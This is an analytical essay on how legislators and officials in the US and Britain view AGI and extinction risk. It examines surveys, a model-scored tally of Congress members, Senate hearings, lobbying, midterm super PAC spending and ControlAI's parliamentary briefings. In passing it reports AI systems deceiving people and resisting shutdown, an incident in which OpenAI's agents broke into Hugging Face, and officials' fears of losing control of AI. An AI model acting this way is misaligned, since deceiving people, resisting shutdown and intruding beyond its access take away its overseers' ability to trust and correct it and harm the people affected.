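JD Vance complained in Paris that the companies most eager for safety rules are often already ahead, and his complaint applies to licences for AI models. Leading companies may also benefit from describing their products as dangerously powerful. IBM has urged lawmakers to avoid licensing and instead make developers and users legally liable for any harm their AI causes, though courts could not compensate anyone after human extinction. IBM also favours open-source models, which outsiders can inspect for dangers. It has commercial reasons for these positions.

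The objection fits licensing better than it fits a ban. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop the leading companies from building what they are racing to build, and Sobel's draft would scale the largest fines to a company's turnover. Some of the Sanders–Casar bill's supporters work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they were speaking for themselves. One of them, the DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". He is unlikely to have said this to promote his employer. A pause could still help the leading companies if they kept selling their existing models while smaller rivals waited for the new department to write its rules.

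## How many officials hold each view

Bernie Sanders and Alex Sobel often talk about superintelligence, but it is unclear how many of their colleagues agree with them. No published survey appears to have asked a representative group of national legislators in any country whether they expect AGI or fear extinction. Researchers have instead surveyed American local officials, congressional aides and national security practitioners, and counted public statements by members of Congress and state committees. One 2023 survey did include national legislators in Britain, but it was about AI in general.

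### Expectations of benefit and harm

The largest of these surveys covers American local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected officials in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and another 504 a year later, after it. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that specialises in such surveys, drew random samples of elected officials from counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents. About 57 percent of respondents leaned Republican and 36 percent Democratic. Their communities tended to be somewhat larger, better educated and more Democratic than average. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, paid for the work.

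The officials said what they expected AI to do between 2025 and 2050. These figures combine both years. The remaining officials expected no effect or didn't know.

| Subject | Expect more or better | Expect less or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in their community | 17% | 48% |
| Incomes in their community | 22% | 41% |
| Quality of life in their community | 29% | 48% |
| Size of the US economy | 38% | 24% |

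More officials expected AI to enlarge the economy than to shrink it, and 62 percent expected more innovation. But they were much more pessimistic about jobs and incomes where they lived. Their view of jobs and incomes is closer to Sanders's than to Vance's, even though most of the sample leaned Republican.

The figures on health are less reliable. Hatz and colleagues say in their summary that 63 percent of officials expected AI to worsen mental health, but in their results they say 49 percent. In the summary, 55 percent expected physical health to get worse and 25 percent expected it to improve. The results add 26 percent who were neutral, which brings the total to 106 percent. Pessimists probably outnumbered optimists on both questions, but we can't say by how much. The officials may have been thinking about screen time or stress rather than new drugs, so we can't tell from their answers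 how many expected AI to cure diseases.

Officials agreed most about surveillance, which 83 percent expected to increase. Sixty-nine percent expected more misinformation, and 64 percent expected worse data security. None of these worries clearly belongs to one of the four views that national politicians usually express. Fifty-six percent thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely, though about a quarter said they didn't know.

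Officials also said whether they expected AI's overall effect on the United States through 2100 to be positive or negative. The share expecting a positive effect fell from 37 percent in 2022 to 22 percent in 2023, while the share expecting a negative effect rose from 35 percent to 55 percent. As part of an experiment, half the officials first read a prompt about children born today who might still be alive in 2100, but it made no statistically significant difference to their answers.

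Different people answered each year, so the survey can't show that any individual changed their mind. Still, a 20-point difference between two random samples of about 500 people is far more than chance would normally produce. The answers about specific effects, such as jobs and surveillance, changed much less, and none of those changes was statistically significant. This may be partly because Hatz and colleagues counted "don't know" answers as neutral in their main analysis. When they instead estimated what those officials would have said, several combined scores were significantly more pessimistic in 2023.

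All these answers measure whether officials found certain effects of AI plausible. Nobody asked them about AGI, loss of control or extinction. An official who feared a rogue superintelligence would presumably have called AI's overall effect very negative, but so might one worried about fake videos.

In Britain, Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy, commissioned YouGov to survey 108 MPs online in May 2023. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44 percent were optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. It follows that at least 21 percent of the MPs were optimistic without feeling that they understood the consequences. Optimism didn't extend to every use of AI: 67 percent were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, according to Carter, in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to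 Do — And Not Do?*

YouGov's sample matched the make-up of the House of Commons and included about one MP in six. Even if those MPs had been chosen at random, the 44 percent could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction. The survey closed on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement came out, and about half of the MPs elected in July 2024 were new to Parliament. Appraise does not appear to have repeated the survey.

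*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of the committees had published reports. Fifteen committees said they wanted to govern AI responsibly, 11 wanted economic growth and 10 wanted better government services. Many named more than one goal.

The researchers scored how thoroughly each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, such as health and education. In each area, a report got no points if it left out the benefits, one if it mentioned them briefly and two if it discussed them in depth. They scored risks the same way, so across the 18 reports an area could get at most 36 points for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. The health benefits included earlier diagnosis and drug discovery, so some state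 officials shared the hope that AI would lead to cures. No committee mentioned any risks in agriculture.

These scores measure only what officials on a committee could agree to publish. They may also reflect who advised them. Of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and only three from civic groups.

### AGI, China and loss of control

The most comprehensive count of views in Congress is an informal one by an independent analyst, who had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each current member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used the results to score each member on three scales: how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a risk to all of humanity, and how far competition with China shaped their views. On the China scale, 0 meant China played no part in a member's position, 50 meant it was one reason among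 several, and 100 meant it was the only reason.

The analyst concluded that about 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously, or roughly 4 percent of the 535 voting members. The published list has 21 names: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. The scores showed no clear relationship between taking AGI seriously and being liberal or conservative.

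Members on the list differed more over what worried them. The analyst said seven worried only or mainly about losing a race with China, and six of those were Republicans. The other fourteen showed at least some concern about safety, and ten of them were Democrats, counting Sanders. In Congress as a whole, most of the members who scored highest on existential risk were Democrats. Members of both parties often brought up China, but the most conservative were more likely to talk only about China.

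#### Why silence doesn't show disbelief

Claude found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members, and the analyst left them out of the charts. We can't count these members as sceptics. Members who work mostly on farming or veterans' issues may have had no reason to discuss AI in public. Some may believe AGI is coming but worry about sounding foolish, and others may have said something at a local meeting that nobody put online. Chueri and Törnberg likewise found that legislators rarely talked about AI in the 33 parliaments they studied.

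The share of Congress that takes AGI seriously is about 4 percent if none of the silent members do, and about 32 percent if all of them do. The true share is probably much nearer the lower figure. Even 32 percent isn't a strict upper limit, because members who have only discussed AI in ordinary terms, such as deepfakes or data centres, may also have private views about AGI. The count measures public statements, so belief may be more or less common than it indicates.

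#### Why the scores are noisy

A language model's scores depend on the wording of the instructions and on which statements it finds. It may score the same statement differently if asked twice. It will also find more quotes from a senator who appears on television every week than from a new member of the House, so it is more likely to find one from the senator that sounds serious about AGI.

Small error rates matter more when the group being counted is small. Suppose 20 of the 384 members with statements take AGI seriously, and the model wrongly adds 2 percent of the other 364. That would add about seven members, making the group look about a third larger than it is. The analyst checked some of the scores and many of the quotes, and found at least one small mistake in a quote. But the analyst didn't measure how often the model agreed with human coders, which Chueri and Törnberg did for their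 model.

Some of the choices on the list are questionable. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is included for saying that AI would probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, which a person could believe without having heard of AGI. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, is included mostly because he recorded a podcast about AI risk in 2023. The list leaves out Ritchie Torres, who talked about superintelligence at the June 2025 hearing on China, and Neal Dunn, who asked about loss of control at the same hearing. The total of about 20 could be roughly right even if some of the names are wrong, but I wouldn't rely on the list to judge whether a particular member takes AGI seriously.

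Britain has no similar count. The nearest thing is the letter that more than 70 MPs and peers signed in September 2026 in support of Sobel's bill. They make up about one in twenty members of the two houses, close to the American figure. But signing meant supporting a ban on superintelligence, so the number of signatories leaves out anyone who takes AGI seriously but prefers another policy, or who wants to build it first.

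#### National security practitioners

People who work on national security seem far more likely to expect AGI soon. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They included retired generals, former senior White House staff, and people still in government. Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026).

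Over half also said that the risk of people losing control of AI and causing a catastrophe was at or above the level they considered acceptable. Because a risk at that level is still acceptable, this doesn't mean that over half found the risk unacceptable. The answers also don't show how large they thought the risk was. Someone who accepts a one-in-a-hundred chance and someone who accepts only one in a million could give the same answer with very different odds in mind.

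At the survey's launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But she said a sizable minority feared that AI was slipping out of human control, with potentially very harmful consequences. Both can be true if many respondents expect people to lose control of some systems without a disaster, or if they took "outside human control" to mean that AI would work without supervision.

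A biosecurity expert at the launch said that 70 percent of respondents believed AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons, and 33 percent believed it would within two or three years. These shares total 103 percent, so presumably respondents could choose more than one answer or the figures come from different questions. Cybersecurity Dive reports that respondents also thought the government relied too heavily on the AI industry's expertise, which could give companies influence over the rules they have to follow.

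This is the only survey here that asks directly about AGI and loss of control, so it is a better measure than the others of how plausible respondents find them. But it isn't a random sample of officials. About 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, so they have probably thought about AGI more than most of their colleagues. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, supported the project and was a partner in it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* web page. The survey also closed just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili says she is sure such incidents would have influenced the results.

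#### What state committees leave out

The state committees hardly discuss these dangers. Migineishvili and colleagues compared the risks in the committees' reports with the AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from 65 research documents.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 48% | 0% |
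| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI having dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| Misinformation | 46% | 44% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| AI working less well for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

There are only 18 reports, so 5 percent is one report and 16 percent is three. The researchers give 13 percent for cyberattacks and weapons in their text, but no whole number of reports out of 18 produces that figure, so the table is probably right. The item on human agency is broader than loss of control because it includes people leaving too many decisions to machines.

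The comparison may make the committees look more neglectful than they were. Researchers wrote the repository's documents specifically to classify AI's risks, so these documents are likely to cover more risks than a report on how a state should use AI. State governments also have little to do with weapons policy. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025, and Vermont's is from 2020, so the committees finished before the incidents of 2026. Even so, it is striking that none of the 18 mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, which is central to Sanders and Sobel's argument. Individual committee members may still have worried about it.

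### Support for regulation

Officials agree much more about whether to regulate AI than about what it will do. Among the local officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed, the share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023. Support rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The overall increase was statistically significant, but the difference between the parties' increases was not, so support may not really have grown more among Republicans than among Democrats.

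Eighty percent of officials wanted stricter data privacy rules, 76 percent wanted retraining for workers at risk of losing their jobs, and 72 percent wanted rules to make sure AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Most opposed a universal basic income. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, so each figure comes from about a third of the sample. The figures don't show why officials supported or opposed a policy.

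Just over half of these officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI (Hatz and colleagues give 52 percent in their summary and 54 percent in their results). Most also thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. That is a reason for caution in applying the results to Washington, or even to state legislatures, where a separate survey reached 129 legislators.

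Congressional aides are closer to national policy, since they draft bills and brief the members who vote on them. CNCT's Capitol Pulse, a regular poll of these aides, asked who should regulate AI. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57 percent wanted a combination of federal and state rules and 37 percent wanted only federal rules. Republican and Democratic aides answered almost identically, although the Trump administration was pressing for federal rules to override state ones. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* also covered the result on 3 February 2026.

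Aides disagreed a little more about whether government or private industry should regulate AI. According to HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI*, 96 percent of Democratic aides and 77 percent of Republican aides preferred government. The headline figure of 86 percent is the average of the two. It gives each party equal weight, so it may differ from the share of all respondents who preferred government.

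These surveys are hard to assess because HillFaith doesn't say how many of the roughly 12,000 aides replied. Surveys of aides can have very few respondents. For the Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024), which was not about AI, researchers invited more than 2,700 senior aides and 138 completed the questionnaire, a response rate of 5 percent.

An aide's answers also may not match the views of the member they work for, though aides may know what their bosses think. Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* bases its headline about lawmakers on a survey of senior aides.

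HillFaith's *Hill GOPers More Likely than Dems to Use AI at Work* reports that 56 percent of aides surveyed said they used AI at work regularly or sometimes. These aides are familiar with current tools, but someone can use a chatbot to summarise letters every day without having heard of AGI.

In an earlier survey, apparently from 2024, only 13 percent of aides thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass*. The share was the same for marijuana industry banking and 82 percent for aviation. These figures are forecasts, and an aide could think AI regulation was urgent but still unlikely to pass.

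### Officials and the public

Few pollsters have asked officials and the public the same question at the same time. The closest matches come from the United States, where three organisations ran or commissioned their own polls in 2026:

- **Annenberg Public Policy Center**, at the University of Pennsylvania, asked about AI's effect on the country and whether government had done enough to regulate it, in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. It surveyed about 1,300 adults in each of two rounds that year, according to its topline report.
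- **Napolitan News Service** commissioned RMG Research to ask registered voters whether programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. Napolitan News Service (2026) also gives results for the same question in 2023 and 2025.
- **Fox News** asked registered voters how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation, as Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports.

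| Subject | Officials | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on the US | Local officials, 2023: 22% positive, 55% negative, up to 2100 (Hatz and colleagues) | Adults, 2026: 17% positive, 42% negative, over the next decade (Annenberg Public Policy Center) |
| Whether AI is good or bad for the US | The same local officials | Voters, June 2023: 35% good, 34% bad (Napolitan News Service) |
| Regulation | Local officials, 2023: 74% want government to regulate AI (Hatz and colleagues) | Voters, May 2026: 77% call it extremely or very urgent (Balara) |

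In the first row, pessimists outnumber optimists by about five to two among both officials and the public. But the two surveys were three years apart, and one asked about effects over a decade while the other asked about effects over most of a century. A person could expect AI to eliminate jobs in the 2030s and still think the country will be better off by 2100.

The Napolitan poll is a better match in timing, because voters answered it in the same season as the second group of local officials. Voters were evenly divided, while officials were clearly pessimistic. Officials may have been more worried than the people who elected them, or the gap may reflect the questions, since voters were judging programs like ChatGPT, which many people found useful, and officials were judging everything AI might do by 2100. Voters' answers also shifted, from 48 percent calling such programs good and 28 percent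 bad in July 2025 to 39 percent for each in March 2026.

The public may have been more pessimistic about jobs than local officials were. Hatz and colleagues cite a 2023 Gallup poll in which three in four Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, while only 48 percent of local officials expected fewer jobs in their own community. Some of that gap could come from asking officials about their own community, since a mayor may think AI will destroy jobs mainly in other places.

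The evidence on regulation is more consistent. Most officials and most of the public want the government to act on AI. In the Annenberg survey, 65 percent of adults, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little.

We can't tell whether British MPs in 2026 were more optimistic about AI than the public. King's College London's own research, described in *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), found that in May 2026 seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. YouGov's 2023 survey asked MPs a more general question, about a technology that most of them had only recently started to hear about.

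Asking people only whether they are optimistic also hides mixed feelings. When YouGov (2026) let American adults choose several words to describe how they felt about advances in AI, 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical". These figures total more than 100 percent, so many people chose at least two. An MP who told YouGov in 2023 that they were optimistic might also have chosen "cautious" if given the option.

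Many of the organisations that pay for these surveys have a stake in the results. The AI Policy Institute, for example, wants public oversight to prevent catastrophes caused by superintelligence, and its sister organisation lobbies for such policies. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports the institute's February 2026 poll of nearly 4,000 likely voters in eight states. A sponsor with a cause can still run a fair poll, but it chooses the questions and which answers to publicise. The same concern applies to two of the main surveys of officials, the local government survey and the national security survey, because groups worried about catastrophic risks from AI supported both. But funding doesn't always determine the questions. The Long-Term Future Fund exists largely because of worries about human survival, yet the local government survey it paid for didn't ask officials about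 extinction.

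## Where officials get their picture of AI, and what persuades them

Most legislators have little time to study AI and few staff to do it for them, so they rely on other people's explanations, though observers disagree about whose. Rachel Leach, who analysed early Senate hearings on AI, argues that senators adopted the technology industry's account of what AI will achieve and how little regulation it needs. Others say advocates brought the fear of extinction into politics. Opponents of regulation say this as a complaint, but ControlAI, the campaign group that wrote Alex Sobel's bill, says something similar with pride. Its head, Andrea Miotti (2026), wrote that "virtually no one" was raising extinction risk directly with lawmakers when the group started.

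### Six Senate hearings

In 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate, a subcommittee of its Judiciary Committee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". Twenty-one people testified for a total of 15 hours, on subjects including general rules for AI, journalism and election deepfakes.

Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented. She then picked out statements from the testimony, usually about three lines long, that expressed a shared way of thinking about AI, and grouped them into themes. She quotes examples of each theme but doesn't count how often it came up, so her study can show that companies and senators said similar things, but not how common those views were.

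One theme was AI's enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the first hearing that he hoped to build tools that would one day help cure cancer, but acknowledged that current systems couldn't. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, which Leach calculates is 222 times the value of the American stock market.

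Another theme was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia said the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause would happen, because companies were in a gold rush.

Leach calls the remaining theme "AI nationalism". Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party. He wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy.

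#### Who influenced whom

Leach says that senators took up these ideas from industry representatives. But Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third. Coons also spoke at the first, and Gupta didn't testify until the fifth. The senators may have picked up these ideas from companies elsewhere, but they can't have learned them from the testimony Leach quotes. The genie is also such a common image that Booker and Dally could have thought of it independently.

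The estimate of $14 quadrillion also came from outside industry. Russell, who gave it, is an academic who had signed the open letter asking for a pause in AI development.

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. Whether they did depends on how one counts people with more than one affiliation.

| Leach's category | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
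| Technology industry and academia or research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia only | 3 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| Government | 1 |
| Academia, formerly civil society | 1 |

Industry's share of witnesses is 38 percent counting only the first row and 62 percent counting the first three. (Leach writes that it was ten of sixteen, which doesn't match her own list.) The larger figure includes Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed the pause letter, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, neither of whom was there to speak for a company. Even on the smaller figure, industry had more witnesses than any other group, and nobody came from a trade union or a consumer organisation.

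#### How Leach's starting point affects her findings

Leach says she was looking for views based on the industry's idea of the public interest. She believes AI models copy instead of learning, and her title calls the shared views "(mis)understandings". Someone who finds forecasts of powerful AI plausible could read the same transcripts and see senators learning from experts.

Her approach also leaves little room for the dangers of AI. Altman told senators his worst fear was that companies like his would cause significant harm to the world, and Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Leach quotes both men, but only to show that they still wouldn't consider slowing AI down. Yet Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for advanced models that same year, so Blumenthal can't have believed Congress was powerless.

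The witnesses at the second hearing, in July 2023, were Russell, Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. All three had signed the extinction statement two months earlier. So more than a year before ControlAI began its campaign, senators were already hearing from people who feared extinction.

### Access to ministers

British government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who writes as lgonza worked with a co-author to count the listed meetings about AI held between October 2024 and December 2025. They found at least 530 across government that involved the AI industry or its supporters. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, accounted for 314 of these, about five a week.

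At that department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all the voices from outside industry. These figures don't quite match, since 28 voices at that ratio imply about 244 from industry, not 314. Meetings and voices may have been counted differently. Either way, about nine voices in ten came from industry.

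Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on their draft. They disclose these ties. They also note that meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

Access also doesn't guarantee agreement. Peter Kyle, who ran the department for most of this period, told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI, and AGI in particular, "would be catastrophic". He had introduced Matt Clifford's plan for AI-led growth a month earlier. In the speech, which *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) quotes, he cited an international scientific report led by Bengio. If Kyle had repeated only what companies want ministers to hear, he would probably have talked only about growth.

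Companies may have more influence over which remedies officials support than over how officials see the danger. In Britain, calls for a ban have come mainly from backbenchers, whom ControlAI briefs. Ministers, whom companies meet far more often, have rejected a ban. But ministers are also responsible for economic growth, so they would have reason to hesitate even if they never met a company.

Backbenchers hear from the industry too. Several MPs and their staff told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. She adds that Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in the United States in 2024. These companies also lobby on subjects such as tax and competition. OpenAI, the only one of the four that mainly makes AI, employed just 18 of the 299.

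### Spending on the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the American midterm elections of November 2026 through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants one set of national AI rules instead of different rules in each state. A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First's main committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

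UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* gives CNBC's calculations of what each side had spent on candidates for Congress by 20 October.

| | Leading the Future | Groups that want stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| General election | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Total | About $34 million | $39 million |

CNBC's overall total was higher, at about $78.5 million, presumably because it includes groups that the table leaves out. The side that wanted stronger rules spent slightly more, largely because of money from an AI company. The claim that officials repeat "the industry's" view is therefore unclear unless the speaker specifies which company.

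The two sides spent the most on a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written AI safety rules. A committee that Anthropic supported spent more, about $15 million, to help him, but he lost 39 percent to 35.

#### What the money can change

The advertisements were aimed at voters and rarely explained AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, that promoted American technology investment in the race to beat China without mentioning AI. Another said Bores's rules would "crush innovation" and "cost New York jobs", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. The same advertisement claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who is in prison for fraud, were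 backing Bores. Popular Information says this was inaccurate, although he had received donations from people in the effective altruism movement, many of whom worry about AI's dangers.

Leading the Future often chose politicians who already agreed with it. When it backed the California congressman Jay Obernolte, it called people like him "proven legislative champions" of AI and innovation, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Such spending can affect who sits in Congress without changing any member's mind.

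It could also make members of Congress afraid to speak. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports a claim by Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. She said that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into staying quiet about AI safety. The campaign against Bores would give other politicians a reason to worry, but nobody appears to have measured whether members now say less about AI.

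The threat may have weakened by the end of the year. Only 5 percent of the two biggest networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). In November, most of Leading the Future's candidates in close races lost, although dozens of others it backed won. Public First's Republican candidates also did badly, according to *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News).

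Donations can help a group get meetings even if the money doesn't win elections. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who were campaign donors. The offices gave more access when they knew the visitors were donors. The experiment wasn't about AI, and it didn't test whether the officials agreed with their visitors afterwards.

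### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI had no contacts in the British Parliament when it began asking members for meetings in late 2024. Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, offered members a 45-minute briefing on the risks of advanced AI and then asked them to sign a statement.

#### What lawmakers didn't know

After briefing more than 70 parliamentarians, García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used a chatbot occasionally, for example to help write a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, who mainly deal with constituents' problems, so offices rarely had anyone who could research AI.

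Policymakers' experience of chatbots often made warnings about AI hard for them to believe. One aide told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* adds that many were very surprised to learn that when an AI deceives people or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to.

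She quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, who found similar gaps in Washington. People in at least five congressional offices did not know that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers, and the director of one district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is.

These are advocates' recollections of private conversations, and advocates tend to remember the most striking ones. But they fit a 2023 YouGov survey in which only a minority of MPs felt they understood AI's consequences. Legislators who know this little are likely to be influenced by whoever explains AI to them first.

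#### How the briefings work

When García Martínez told people that AI could cause extinction, they asked why they should believe her. She started showing them the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories instead. Lawmakers would look through the names and see that people building AI had signed it.

Some replied that chief executives exaggerate AI's power in order to attract investment. She would then point to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares. She also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before anyone uses them.

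She tried to keep her arguments simple enough for a politician to repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built". She also learned to suggest a next step early in the meeting, after one parliamentarian interrupted to ask what they could do about the problem.

She noticed little difference between parties. A background in computer science, an interest in environmental problems or having a child who worked in technology seemed to matter more. The American analyst likewise found that members of Congress who take AGI seriously are about as likely to be Republicans as Democrats.

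#### How many signed

By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff only. About 42 percent were with MPs or their offices, 35 percent with members of the House of Lords and 22 percent with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

In May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed the statement. A year later, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and lgonza and the co-author put the signing rate at about 48.5 percent among politicians who hadn't already supported the campaign. By 5 May 2026, the statement had 125 signatories.

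If all 160 meetings counted towards that rate, they would have produced about 78 signatures, which would leave roughly 47 politicians who signed without being persuaded in a meeting. lgonza and the co-author estimate that constituents' emails account for only five to ten of them. Some of the others may have followed colleagues. García Martínez says that after the first 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing her to other members and the campaign spread more easily. The success rate would also rise if those introductions led her to people who were already sympathetic.

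lgonza and the co-author say the signatories make up 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians, but they don't say how many parliamentarians they counted. Their figure implies about 1,404 seats, which is too few. The House of Commons has 650 members, the House of Lords had roughly 830 in early 2026, and the three devolved legislatures had 279 between them before the elections that May.

| | Signatories | Members | Share |
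|---|---|---|---|
| Westminster | 93 | About 1,480 | 6% |
| Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland | 32 | 279 | 11% |
| Total | 125 | About 1,760 | 7% |

The size of the Lords changes often, but the overall figure stays at about 7 percent for any realistic number of peers. Only the members at Westminster can vote on most of the laws that ControlAI wants, so 6 percent is the more useful figure for judging its influence on national policy.

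ControlAI's campaign was still fast. lgonza and a co-author say it collected its signatures in sixteen months, counting from December 2024. García Martínez says she began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024, which would make it about twenty months, or about 75 signatures a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians, or about 45 a year, even though Parliament had already declared a climate emergency.

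#### What the signatures mean

Staff and MPs had warned García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement with the word "extinction" in it. The statement uses the word to report others' views, saying that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then says that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful models.

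A member could honestly sign all this while thinking extinction very unlikely. García Martínez treats a signature as evidence that the member understands and cares about the problem, but it is better evidence that the member accepts there is a serious security risk and wants regulation.

Members who agree to a meeting also select themselves. García Martínez first approached parliamentarians with an interest in AI, and although she later contacted many others, sceptics can ignore her email. The success rate therefore doesn't show that half of Parliament would sign after a briefing. Because members may seem to agree out of politeness, García Martínez looks for commitments such as a signature or an introduction to a colleague, but some may sign out of politeness too and never mention the subject again.

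Some signatories also spoke in debates, questioned ministers, and proposed NC12, the amendment on emergency shutdown powers. The briefings may not have changed many minds, but they probably gave members already uneasy about AI the arguments and allies they needed to speak publicly.

ControlAI has since taken this approach abroad. By March 2026, it said it had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. Miotti says its work led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence in Canada. He testified at them, as did several other people who warn about extinction. ControlAI's access to lawmakers deserves as much scrutiny as technology companies' access to the Senate hearings.

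### Where the fear of extinction comes from

Lord Hunt, the Labour peer who asked the British government about a moratorium on superintelligence, describes some of the sources of his concern in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He mentions ControlAI but rests most of his argument on other people's warnings. He quotes Amodei on powerful AI that could, at worst, destroy all life on Earth. He also cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in, and refers to the head of MI5 and a report by the government's AI Security Institute.

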